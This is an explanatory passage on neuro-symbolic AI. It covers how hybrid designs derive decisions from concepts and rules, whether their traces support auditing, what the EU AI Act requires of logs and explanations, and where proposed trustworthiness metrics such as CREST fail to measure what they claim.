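# Neuro-symbolic AI and its claimed auditability: what trustworthiness measurement for hybrid systems would need to show

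## What a neuro-symbolic system is and how it reaches a decision

A neuro-symbolic system, or hybrid system, is an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which a neural network and an explicit symbolic component both contribute to the decision. The neural network handles raw input such as images or free text. The symbolic component holds statements in a formal language, for instance "if there is a red light, stop", and uses logic to derive conclusions from them. Supporters often call such systems auditable, meaning that an outsider can reconstruct a decision from records and tell whether it was properly made. Judging that claim requires knowing how these systems get from an input to a decision, which they do in several ways.

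### The two parts and why people join them

A neural network is a long chain of numerical operations. Training adjusts the numbers in it, example by example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The trained network handles noisy input well, but what it has learned is stored in large arrays of numbers, and a single number usually means almost nothing by itself. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* that a symbolic representation, unlike these arrays, has a set of symbols and a grammar for combining them without limit, and that each symbol and each permitted combination can carry a meaning. The expression "pedestrian or red light" meets these criteria, while a fixed-length list of activations from the middle of a network does not.

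The neural and symbolic parts have roughly complementary strengths. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026), symbolic systems break down when information is incomplete and become too slow in complex settings, while neural networks learn well from data but often lack explicit reasoning. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Sheth, Roy and Gaur, 2023) describes the same division as one between perception, which turns raw data into symbols, and cognition, which relates those symbols to background knowledge.

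Symbolic AI laid the foundations of the field before the 1990s but struggled with scale and noisy sensory input, according to Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then produced the large advances in vision, speech and language. In 2020 d'Avila Garcez and Lamb argued in *Neurosymbolic AI* for a "third wave" that combines the two, on the grounds that deep learning was brittle and hard to explain and needed a lot of data and energy. One of their examples is a network that adds two handwritten digits. Once people know that the network computes addition, they would rather use a symbolic procedure that adds exactly and also works for numbers outside the training data.

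### A car that must stop

A simple driving task shows the pieces at work. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light ahead. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this task as their main illustration, in a simplified form of a real dataset of dashcam images. The decision, "stop" or "go", is the label. Three components produce it:

- The concept extractor is a neural network that maps the image to concepts. A concept is a named, human-readable property of the input, here "pedestrian" and "red light". The extractor usually outputs a probability for each.
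- The rules, or prior knowledge, are formal statements that link concepts to permitted decisions. Here there is one rule: (pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop, where ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "exactly when".
- The inference layer is the symbolic part that derives the label from the concepts and the rules.

The rule does not refer to pixels. The network identifies pedestrians from them, because nobody can write down by hand which patterns of pixels amount to a pedestrian.

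If the extractor were always certain, the inference layer would only have to look up the answer in a truth table. In practice it has to work with probabilities. Suppose that for one image the extractor outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". A probabilistic inference layer goes through every combination of concepts and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to a given label:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), where the sum runs over every c that, together with K, entails y

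Here x is the image, y a label, c one combination of concept values and K the rules. To say that c and K entail y means that y must be true whenever they are. The general version in Marconato and colleagues also divides by a normalising constant, for rules that leave more than one label open or none. The driving rule fixes exactly one label for each combination, so the constant is 1. If the two concepts are independent given the image, the calculation looks like this:

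| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label the rule entails |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The probabilities in the first three rows add up to 0.92. A quicker way to calculate this is to subtract from 1 the probability of the one combination that permits driving on: P(stop) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

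Two yes-or-no concepts give four rows, but twenty give more than a million, and no efficient method is known for computing the sum in the worst case. Practical systems handle this by first compiling the rules into a compact circuit that reuses repeated parts of the sum.

### Where the rules act

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrid systems into six types by how closely the two parts are integrated, and others have since proposed rival schemes. Scaraggi and colleagues note that none is generally accepted. Someone trying to follow a single decision probably most needs to know where in the system the rules are applied, because the guarantees depend on this.

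In DeepProbLog, the rules are part of the inference layer and compute the decision. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts carry probabilities, by having neural networks supply some of those probabilities. For the car, the network would supply 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and the program would do the calculation in the table. The result is a smooth function of the network's outputs, so the network can be trained by backpropagation through the calculation. The slope of P(stop) is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with respect to the red-light probability and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 with respect to the pedestrian probability. When the correct label is "stop", most of the correction therefore goes to the red-light probability, which was already high.

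Manhaeve and colleagues tested the design on pairs of handwritten digits for which the training data gave only the sum. The program contained the definition of addition, and the network had to learn to recognise the digits. The combined system scored higher than a purely neural baseline after fewer training steps, and a small change to the program extended it from single digits to longer numbers. In another experiment, the system learned a game of chance with a coin and two urns of coloured balls from 256 rounds labelled only with their outcomes. It then got all 64 test rounds right, and its networks had also learned to recognise the coins and the colours.

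The same sum can serve as a training penalty instead. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the semantic loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a rule, up to a constant factor. For the image above, with a factor of 1, the penalty is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.08 if the correct label is "stop" and −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 if it is "go". Training minimises the ordinary loss plus w times the semantic loss, where w sets how much the rule counts.

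In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits using only 100 labelled images and a large number of unlabelled ones. The only rule was that exactly one of the ten digit outputs must be true. The network reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for one trained on the labelled images alone. Much of that gain probably did not need logic, since a generic penalty on undecided outputs reached 96.3%, but there is no obvious way to extend that penalty to more complicated rules. When designers build a driving system this way, a single network outputs both the concepts and the label. The rule shapes the network during training, but the trained network produces "stop" or "go" directly, without applying the rule.

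Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic to replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The later paper *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) recommends a version in which "not a" has the value 1 − a, "a and b" has the value ab, and "a or b" has the value a + b − ab. For the car, "red light or pedestrian" gets 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92.

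Whether the fuzzy result matches the probabilistic one depends on how the rule is written. "Pedestrian or pedestrian" is logically the same as "pedestrian", so its probability stays at 0.2, but the fuzzy formula gives 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36. Training moves the degree to which the rules hold closer to 1. To make a decision, the system takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies this approach to loan applications, using a neural network to compute how true it is that an application belongs among the approved ones.

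Abductive learning runs the rules in the opposite direction, from the label back to the concepts. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, modelled it on the decipherment of Mayan numerals, in which Charles Bowditch guessed at the reading of a sign, checked whether the dates on the tablet then added up, and revised the guess if they did not. Suppose a second dashcam image gets 0.3 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The most likely reading is that neither is present, so the rule yields "go", but the training label is "stop". The system now proceeds in two steps, which *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) sets out in general form:

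1. Abduction lists every combination of concepts that would entail the correct label: red light only, pedestrian only, or both.
2. Selection picks the candidate closest to what the extractor predicted. Measured by probability, the candidates score 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so "red light only" wins.

The winning combination becomes the training target for the extractor. If the street actually had a pedestrian and no traffic light, that target is wrong, and later rounds of training can reinforce the error. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) directly addresses the current research question of which explanation training settles on when several fit the rules. The design is appealing because it can use ordinary true-or-false logic, since training never has to compute slopes through it. At decision time, the extractor predicts the concepts and the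 rules derive the label from them.

In the last design, an outside program does the reasoning. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a large language model to translate a problem from English into logical formulas, a symbolic solver to reason with them, and an interpreter to turn the solver's result back into words. When the solver could not process a formula, the language model received the error message and tried again. For the car, the language model would receive the stopping policy and a description such as "the light ahead is red". It would write a formula for each, and the solver would derive "stop".

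On five sets of logic problems, this scored on average 39.2% better than asking the language model directly and 18.4% better than asking it to reason step by step in words. Those results come from 2023 models and are little guide to how today's would perform. The division of labour is still in use, though. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) lists it as one of the two main approaches to logical problems with language models, and names the theorem prover Z3 as a typical solver. The language model may write both the rules and the facts in this design, whereas in the other four people usually write the rules and the network supplies the facts. Designers can also fix the rules in advance in a rule engine and let the model fill in only the facts of the case.

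### Putting rules into a network and getting them out

Rule injection means making a neural network follow symbolic knowledge that people have written down. Rule extraction means expressing what a trained network has learned in symbolic form. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare injection to a compiler, which turns a readable program into machine code, and extraction to a decompiler, which does the reverse. Ciatto and colleagues reviewed 117 methods of injection and 132 of extraction.

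The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks both build rules into the loss function used to train the network. Designers can also build the network so that its layout mirrors the steps of evaluating a formula, or convert the knowledge into numerical vectors and train on those.

Extraction starts with a network that may never have contained a rule, such as one that maps dashcam images directly to "stop" or "go". An extraction method might probe this network with many inputs, record how the output changes, and write rules that reproduce the pattern, such as "if there is a red light, then stop". These rules describe the network but don't change how it decides. In DeepProbLog, by contrast, the system could not reach a decision without the rule.

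### What the training data contain

The driving example has two concepts and one label. Marconato and colleagues report that developers train most predictors of this kind on labels alone, because marking every concept in every image is expensive. The training set for the car then consists of dashcam images labeled only "stop" or "go", with no record of which images contain a pedestrian. The extractor has to learn "pedestrian" and "red light" indirectly, through the rule, and any assignment of concepts that leads to the right label lowers the loss, even if the concepts are wrong.

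## Auditability, and the argument that hybrid systems have it

Wrong concepts that a system learns in this way end up in its records. How much this matters to someone checking its decisions depends on what auditability requires.

### What auditability is

The outsider who audits a decision could be a regulator, an insurer or an expert witness, and usually has no particular reason to trust the people who built the system. To reconstruct the decision from records, they need to know the input, which version of the system processed it and how it produced the output. To judge whether the decision was proper, they also need a standard, normally the policy the operator had to follow.

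Several related terms are often used in place of auditability. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) at one point defines auditing as an architecture's capacity for transparency and interpretability. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from those two properties but merges it with accountability. A system can have any one of these four properties, or explainability, without the others. The table illustrates each of the five with a self-driving car. Nobody has to answer for the car's decisions unless the table mentions it.

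| Property | Meaning | A car with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the system's parts | The maker publishes the code and every number in a huge neural network. Nobody can follow how it works, and the car stores no records. |
| Interpretability | A person can follow how the system works | The car decides by ten simple rules that its engineers understand. The maker keeps them secret, and the car gives no reasons and stores no records. |
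| Explainability | The system supplies reasons for individual decisions | A secret network drives. A second program displays a plausible reason for each stop and then deletes it. |
| Accountability | Someone has to answer for the decisions | A secret network drives and the car stores no records, but the law makes the maker pay for every crash. |
| Auditability | An outsider can reconstruct a decision and tell whether it was proper | A secret network drives. A tamper-proof recorder stores the images, the decisions and the software version. Inspectors can rerun the network on the images and look for red lights at which the car failed to stop. |

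The auditable car contains no rules or symbols. Inspectors can still check it because the stopping policy concerns only what the car does, which they can judge from a picture of the street. Other policies concern the reasons for a decision. If a lender may not take ethnicity into account, a refusal can look normal and still be improper. Inspectors could change the applicant's ethnicity and rerun the system, but it might be using an address or a first name as a proxy for ethnicity. They would want to know what produced the refusal, and this is probably where a hybrid system can help most.

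### Verification, traceability and correction

Guo and colleagues make the most systematic case for hybrid systems. Their complaint is that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, check whether a company has procedures for handling risk and never reach the decisions themselves. To close this gap, they ask for three capabilities:

- **Verification:** someone can prove that the system obeys a given rule for every possible input. For the car, this could be a proof that it never outputs "go" when the extractor has reported a red light.
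- **Traceability:** an auditor can reconstruct the chain of reasoning that led to a decision. The steps have to come out of the computation itself, which excludes explanations that a second, simpler model produces afterwards.
- **Correction:** people can fix the system's behaviour without fully retraining it, for instance by editing a rule.

Traceability provides the reconstruction half of auditability. Verification helps with the other half, but only for properties that someone has specified formally. Correction is useful after an audit has found a fault, but it isn't needed to find one.

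Guo and colleagues then rate five families of hybrid design:

| Design | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network extracts concepts and a separate component decides | low | high | high |
| Rules shape the training loss, as in Logic Tensor Networks | medium | medium | low |
| A logic program contains the network, as in DeepProbLog | medium | high | medium |
| A symbolic solver decides and a network guides its search | high | high | low |
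| A language model draws on a graph of linked facts | low | high | high |

These ratings come from reasoning about how each design works, not from measurements, and at least one looks too high. Guo and colleagues rate the language model with a graph of facts low for verification because the model may produce a fabricated answer instead of using the graph. If that can happen, a list of the facts the model retrieved does not establish why it gave its answer, so by their own definition its traceability rating should be lower too.

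The survey's selection of papers also limits what it can show. Guo and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for work from January 2020 to January 2026. They found 195 records, removed duplicates to leave 191, and kept 150, of which 119 came from Google Scholar. To qualify, a paper had to propose or evaluate a hybrid architecture specifically for verification, traceability or correction, in a field such as healthcare, finance or autonomous systems. The 150 papers are therefore mostly by people who set out to build something auditable, which makes them a good guide to what researchers have tried but poor evidence of how often it works.

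Much of the evidence in the survey does not concern auditing. Two of the results, for example, measure accuracy and trust, and neither involves an outsider finding a wrong decision. In a study of medical reports by Prenosil and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 combined with a rule-based expert system decided without error which patients qualified for a study. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.00, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 alone. Guo and colleagues also describe a rise in clinicians' trust from about 67% to 94% when hybrid explanations replaced purely neural ones. More trust is good only if the system deserves it, and although they say the finding recurs across several studies, they cite only one.

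The survey concludes that purely neural systems are structurally unsuited to auditing and that hybrid systems are "the essential infrastructure for auditability". But it also describes a "Faithfulness Problem", in which systems may take shortcuts to correct answers, and an auditor cannot trust a log if the actual computation departed from the logic in it. Guo and colleagues add that formal reasoning traces appear in only a small fraction of the literature, and they call for standard measures of whether a recorded process is the real one. The survey's conclusion seems too firm while those measures are missing.

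### Who else makes the claim

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, make a more careful version of the argument in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*. They consider quality management in drug manufacturing, where staff have to investigate every fault in a fixed sequence of steps and approvals. They propose using a symbolic model of the process to determine which step comes next, and a language model to do the work within each step. For example, when the language model has to rate a fault as minor, major or critical, the symbolic layer checks that the answer is one of those three words and that a critical rating triggers a report to the regulator.

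Rombach and colleagues call the symbolic trace "faithful by construction" and accept that the language model's account of its reasons may not be faithful. They want audit files to mark which parts the structure guarantees and which are best guesses. They also acknowledge that the model can return a correctly formatted severity rating that is wrong. They promise that nobody can skip a step or an approval, but they present even this as a research agenda whose feasibility remains to be shown.

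Public projects tend to promise more. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (November 2026) announced a system that can "reason through a problem and show its work". The US Department of Energy funds it through the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. One of its two test cases is weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer. Neural networks learn to spot defects such as cracks and porosity, and a knowledge graph links each defect to possible causes. If the system finds porosity, it can follow the links to a possible cause, such as an electrode that moved too fast, and suggest an adjustment for the welder to check.

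According to Penn State, the system can explain its recommendations because it can follow these links. The links explain why porosity points to electrode speed, but not why the network identified a patch of the image as porosity. If the network misidentified the patch, the explanation would be just as fluent. The team is still building the system, so there are no results to judge it by.

Companies have claimed auditability for autonomous vehicles. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026), a promotional trade-press article, describes a project by Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies. The partners turned traffic laws into machine-readable rules, and a reasoning engine continuously checks the vehicle's behaviour against them. Larkin describes the result as "deterministic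 evidence explaining why an autonomous vehicle made every decision". Such a checker can show that a manoeuvre was legal if its information about the street is correct. It can show why the vehicle made the manoeuvre only if the vehicle also used those rules to choose it.

### The argument in five premises

The claims differ in scope but rely on roughly the same argument, which needs five premises:

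1. Each decision depends on the symbols and on nothing that bypasses them.
2. Each symbol stands for the thing it is named after.
3. The rules express the policy.
4. The system applies the rules correctly, and the trace records this.
5. A person can use the trace to find wrong decisions.

If all five are true, the trace is enough to audit a decision. The sections on consistency, grounding, formalisation and explanation cover the evidence for them. The driving example shows that any of them can fail while the trace shows no error.

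**The output can bypass the symbols.** Suppose a car's trace reads "red light: yes, pedestrian: no, therefore stop". If developers trained the car with the semantic loss, a single network outputs the concepts and the label side by side, and the label may be a response to something else, such as the brake lights of the car in front. Red lights and brake lights usually appear together at busy junctions, so an auditor who has read a thousand such traces will expect the car to stop at a red light on an empty road. With no brake lights ahead, it may not. If it doesn't, the log will show the contradiction, "red light: yes" next to "go", but only after the car has crossed the junction. DeepProbLog prevents this by computing the label from the concepts, although a concept's probability can still carry information unrelated to its name.

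**The symbols stand for the wrong things.** The car must stop for either a pedestrian or a red light, so an extractor that has learned to report each as the other will still get every stopping label right. When the car stops for a child on a crossing, the trace records "red light: yes, pedestrian: no, therefore stop". The logic is valid and the car did the right thing, but a city that used these logs to find where cars stop for pedestrians would instead find where they stop for red lights.

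**The rules don't express the policy.** The stopping policy specifies only when the car must stop. The formal version, (pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop, means "exactly when", so it also requires the car to drive on whenever there is neither. If a tree has fallen across the road, the extractor correctly reports no pedestrian and no red light, the inference layer correctly derives "go", and every line of the trace is true. An auditor who takes the rules as the standard will find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, they would have to check the policy in ordinary language and ask what its writers wanted to happen in cases they hadn't listed.

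**The trace records something that didn't happen.** If an update fails, the car may keep an old rule file that mentions only red lights. A pedestrian steps out and the car drives on. But the logging software did receive the update, and it recomputes the derivation from the stored concepts: "pedestrian: yes, red light: no, therefore stop". The log then shows a stop that never happened. Al-Refai and colleagues list versioned policies and tamper-evident logs among the requirements of accountability and auditability. A version number, together with a record of the command actually sent to the brakes, would expose this fault. The premise that the trace records what happened is probably the easiest of the five to secure, since it mostly takes ordinary software engineering.

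**Mistakes are hard to find from traces alone.** Even an extractor with a sound concept of "pedestrian" will sometimes miss one at night. The trace then reads "pedestrian: no, red light: no, therefore go", just as it would on an empty road. An auditor needs the image or a second sensor to tell the two cases apart. A car that makes ten decisions a second also produces 36,000 traces an hour, nearly all of them unremarkable. Investigators know which traces to open after a crash, but someone looking for near misses does not.

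Designers can do much to prevent two of these failures through the architecture, by making the symbols determine the label and by keeping an accurate log. But no architecture ensures that the symbol "pedestrian" picks out pedestrians, that the rule allows for fallen trees, or that an auditor will notice a missing person in a line of text. Penn State and Larkin both base their arguments on the readability of links and rules, which doesn't rule out most of these failures.

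### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Three of the Act's provisions bear on auditability.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the full list of purposes. The logs must capture events that help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and events that help the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor it. Other articles require both the provider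 and the deployer to keep the logs for at least six months.

Article 12 does not require logs to record the reasons for a system's output. It prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of use and the input that led to a match. For other systems, a log of inputs, outputs, times and errors might well be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that it is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from muddled roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs miss. Fuller records of who did what would address that gap, but they would not establish why the system produced a particular output.

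For transparency, Article 13 requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. That wording seems to allow systems with no such ability.

Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers systems in most of the Annex III categories. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An invented reason could hardly count as meaningful, so the article presumably requires honesty, but it does not require anyone to demonstrate that the stated reasons are the ones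 that produced the output.

This may be a smaller loss for many people than it sounds. Guo and colleagues cite Schmude and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and distinguished explaining how a system works from explaining why a decision was appropriate under legal and ethical standards. Someone who wants to challenge a refused loan mainly needs the second kind of explanation.

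The AI Act requires records and usable information but does not explicitly require faithful reasons. EU data protection law comes closer to requiring them. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. That right covers decisions that a machine makes essentially alone, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part.

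Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

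Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. People probably cannot make much use of the right before then.

The car in the driving example falls largely outside these rules. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to the products in Section B of Annex I, which include motor vehicles, and Articles 12, 13 and 86 are not among them. Legislation for each sector is supposed to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 eventually. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into Section B as well.

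It is still unclear what an adequate log looks like for systems the Act does cover. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume they comply, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems as published, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still working on the rest.

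The amendments also list technology codes that outside assessors must use to state which kinds of system they are competent to examine. The list has one code for symbolic AI and several for machine learning, but none for a combination of the two. An assessor of a hybrid system would presumably need both kinds of expertise and would have to work out independently how to examine the link between the parts.

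## The trustworthiness metrics proposed for hybrid systems

An assessor could start from the metrics researchers have proposed for hybrid systems. These metrics cover qualities such as consistency, robustness and transparency, and most are meant to produce a number. That number is useful only if it measures the quality the metric is named after, and several fall short of that.

### Measurement validity

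Measurement validity is the degree to which a metric measures the quality it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology and education, where researchers often want to measure something they can't observe directly, such as mathematical ability. They have to define the quality and then pick something observable to stand in for it, and either step can go wrong. If a mathematics test consists of long word problems, a pupil who calculates well but reads slowly will do badly, so the test partly measures reading.

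*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a network that can obey a rule while misreading its inputs. The network receives three images of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule every time by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. It would then score 100% on a metric that measures how often its outputs obey the rule.

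That score is a valid measure of rule compliance, since the outputs never contradict the rule, but not of whether the network can read digits. A developer who presented it as evidence of sound reasoning would be misleading people. The score's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Marra and colleagues make the same point about formal guarantees, which cover what the user wanted only if the specification captures it and the symbols keep their intended meaning.

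A simple way to check a metric without running experiments is to look for a system that has the quality the metric is meant to measure but would score badly, or one that lacks it but would score well. Experiments are more thorough, but this check already finds problems in most of the proposed metrics.

### CREST

Gaur and Sheth (2023), in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, proposed CREST, a framework for large language models that draw on structured knowledge such as clinical guidelines. Several models work together, and an evaluator built from a guideline or a knowledge graph rewards them during training when their output fits that knowledge. The main application is mental health. Gaur and Sheth argue that people trust a system if it is explainable and safe, and that both of these require it to be consistent and reliable. They describe the four qualities as follows:

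- **Consistency:** the response stays the same however users phrase a question, as long as the facts, context and intent are the same. The proposed measure is BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning.
- **Reliability:** the extent to which a person can trust what the model generates. The proposed measure is agreement among several models, corrected for chance with a statistic called kappa, although models can also agree on the same mistake.
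- **User-level explainability:** users understand how the system reaches its outputs well enough to reduce their oversight and checking. Experts inspect a map of which words the model connects to which clinical concepts, and they review explanations that a language model writes with the help of guidelines.
- **Safety:** there is no one-sentence definition, but there are three components, namely staying grounded in the instructions, complying with users' preferences and policies, and avoiding harmful results even while following instructions. Domain experts should set the standard.

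The definition of explainability is a poor fit for auditing because it counts an explanation as a success if it leads users to check less, which a persuasive but invented explanation would also do. An auditor needs explanations that make checking easier. The proposed map is also a problem because it shows the model's attention, the numerical weights it gives to different words. Gaur and Sheth warn elsewhere in the paper that explanations derived from attention after training may be coincidental and not reflect how the model decided.

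Gaur and Sheth's first experiment used a single question. A user asks GPT-3.5 whether sudden panic attacks make him a bad boyfriend, weird or insane, and the model also receives an instruction about honest communication with one's partner. Its first answer was reassuring, but when Gaur and Sheth rephrased the question, it replied that he was of course a bad partner. Six of 20 runs produced bad answers of this kind. From this they estimate that if 100 million people used such a model and 30% of them asked moral questions, about 9 million could receive a harmful response. But six out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and the rate for one question is weak evidence of the rate for others.

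The second, much larger experiment tested seven language models on 20,000 examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a dataset that pairs questions with moral rules of thumb. Gaur and Sheth rephrased the questions for 1,000 rounds per example while keeping the instructions the same. To measure consistency, they asked each model what rule it had learned and used BERTScore to compare its answer with the actual rule. To measure safety, they used the language model BART to score the tone of the responses.

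GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude followed the instructions more closely than Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, but even their similarity scores stayed below 0.5. Gaur and Sheth conclude that the models are unsafe and unexplainable. These models are now several generations old, so the scores no longer matter much, but the choice of metrics is still instructive.

The consistency metric doesn't match the definition of consistency. A model could score high by reciting its rule word for word while contradicting itself from one version of a question to the next, or score low for describing its rule clumsily even though it gave every version the same answer. The safety metric has a similar problem, because a friendly answer can be dangerous ("Of course, a few extra sedatives won't hurt") and a blunt one can be safe ("Stop taking those pills and call a doctor"). A similarity below 0.5 also doesn't show that a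 model ignored its instructions, since Gaur and Sheth themselves note that the scores have no threshold and only allow comparisons.

Even a better consistency metric would need pairs of questions that mean the same thing. One of their examples is "Should girls be given the car?" and "Should girls be allowed to drive the car?". An automatic measure of paraphrasing gave this pair a score of more than 0.90, so they expected similar answers, but ChatGPT was unsure about the first question and confident about the second. That difference seems reasonable, because whether to hand over a car depends on who is asking and whether they have a licence, while the second question sounds like one about equal rights. A consistency score based on this pair would penalise a model for making a sensible distinction.

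The last experiment tested CREST itself on PRIMATE, a dataset for detecting depression with the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question questionnaire. It compared GPT-3.5, which received only a prompt, with an ensemble of two 11-billion-parameter models with added clinical knowledge. The ensemble did 6% better at predicting the yes-or-no label for each of the nine questions and 21% better at generating questions that resemble those in the PHQ-9.

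The first result measures ordinary accuracy. The second is probably due largely to the design, since models that learn from clinical questionnaires tend to produce similar questions. Neither result measures whether answers stay consistent when questions are rephrased, whether explanations match how the model reached its answers, or whether the advice is safe. Gaur and Sheth call the results preliminary and leave quantitative metrics for reliability, safety and user-level explainability to future work, so CREST mostly offers definitions for now.

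### The EU's seven requirements, adapted to hybrid systems

The European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which predate the AI Act and are not legally binding, contain seven requirements. In *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2023), Agiollo and Omicini object that the guidelines treat every part of a system as a black box, even when its symbolic part is readable. They rewrite each requirement for systems that use rule injection or rule extraction, and then look for metrics. The table summarises the results.

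| EU requirement | Hybrid version | Metrics they found | Metrics they found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | How far combining the two parts improves oversight | Users' ratings of how predictable the system is | How much injected knowledge the network absorbs; how much extracted knowledge people can correct and put back |
| Robustness and safety | How combining the parts affects stability | Loss of accuracy as inputs change slightly | Integration stability; stability when rules contain errors or have an equivalent form |
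| Privacy and data governance | Quality of the data and the rules | Label noise, class imbalance, missing values | Overlap between data and rules; quality of the rules |
| Transparency | Gain over the neural part alone | Simplicity, breadth and fidelity of explanations | Explanation quality before and after combining; cost of extracting explanations |
| Fairness | Bias that arises from combining the parts | General measures, such as equal approval rates across groups | A way to trace bias to particular rules or to the combination |
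| Environmental and societal well-being | Savings in resources | Energy, memory, data and response time compared with a neural system | Carbon footprint of the whole infrastructure; efficiency of rule extraction |
| Accountability | Gain in the ability to answer for decisions | The same as for transparency | How much explanations change when inputs change slightly |

The measure of absorbed knowledge would be valuable for designs such as the semantic loss, in which rules only shape training, because an auditor would want to know how much of the rule the finished network absorbed. Agiollo and Omicini give no formula. The obvious candidate is the share of test images on which the network obeys the rule, but this can include compliance that the network learned from the data. If a network trained without the rule obeys it on 95% of images and one trained with it obeys it on 97%, the rule accounts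 for two percentage points of that 97%. A valid metric would have to include this comparison.

Integration stability, proposed as a robustness metric, is the share of symbolic elements that the combined model has integrated correctly. As described, it is almost the same quantity as absorbed knowledge, which belongs to a different requirement. Adding up scores for the seven requirements would therefore count nearly the same quantity twice.

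The most concrete proposal is to train the same system twice, using two sets of rules that are logically equivalent but written differently, and compare the results. DeepProbLog should pass this test, apart from random variation between training runs, because its calculation depends only on which combinations of concepts satisfy the rules. Systems based on fuzzy logic might not, since the usual formula gives "pedestrian or pedestrian" a higher value than "pedestrian". A failure would matter to an auditor because rewording the rules could change how the car drives, even if the policy stayed the same.

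The gain in transparency compares explanations from the hybrid system with those from its neural part alone. This helps researchers decide whether the symbolic part was worth adding, but it is less useful for judging a finished system. If one system improves from 0.1 to 0.4 and another from 0.6 to 0.8, the first has the larger gain, but the second is still easier to understand. Marra and colleagues also note that explanations from the symbolic layer don't cover how the network produced its symbols. A transparency metric based on those explanations could therefore rise a great deal without making it any clearer how the network got from an image to "pedestrian".

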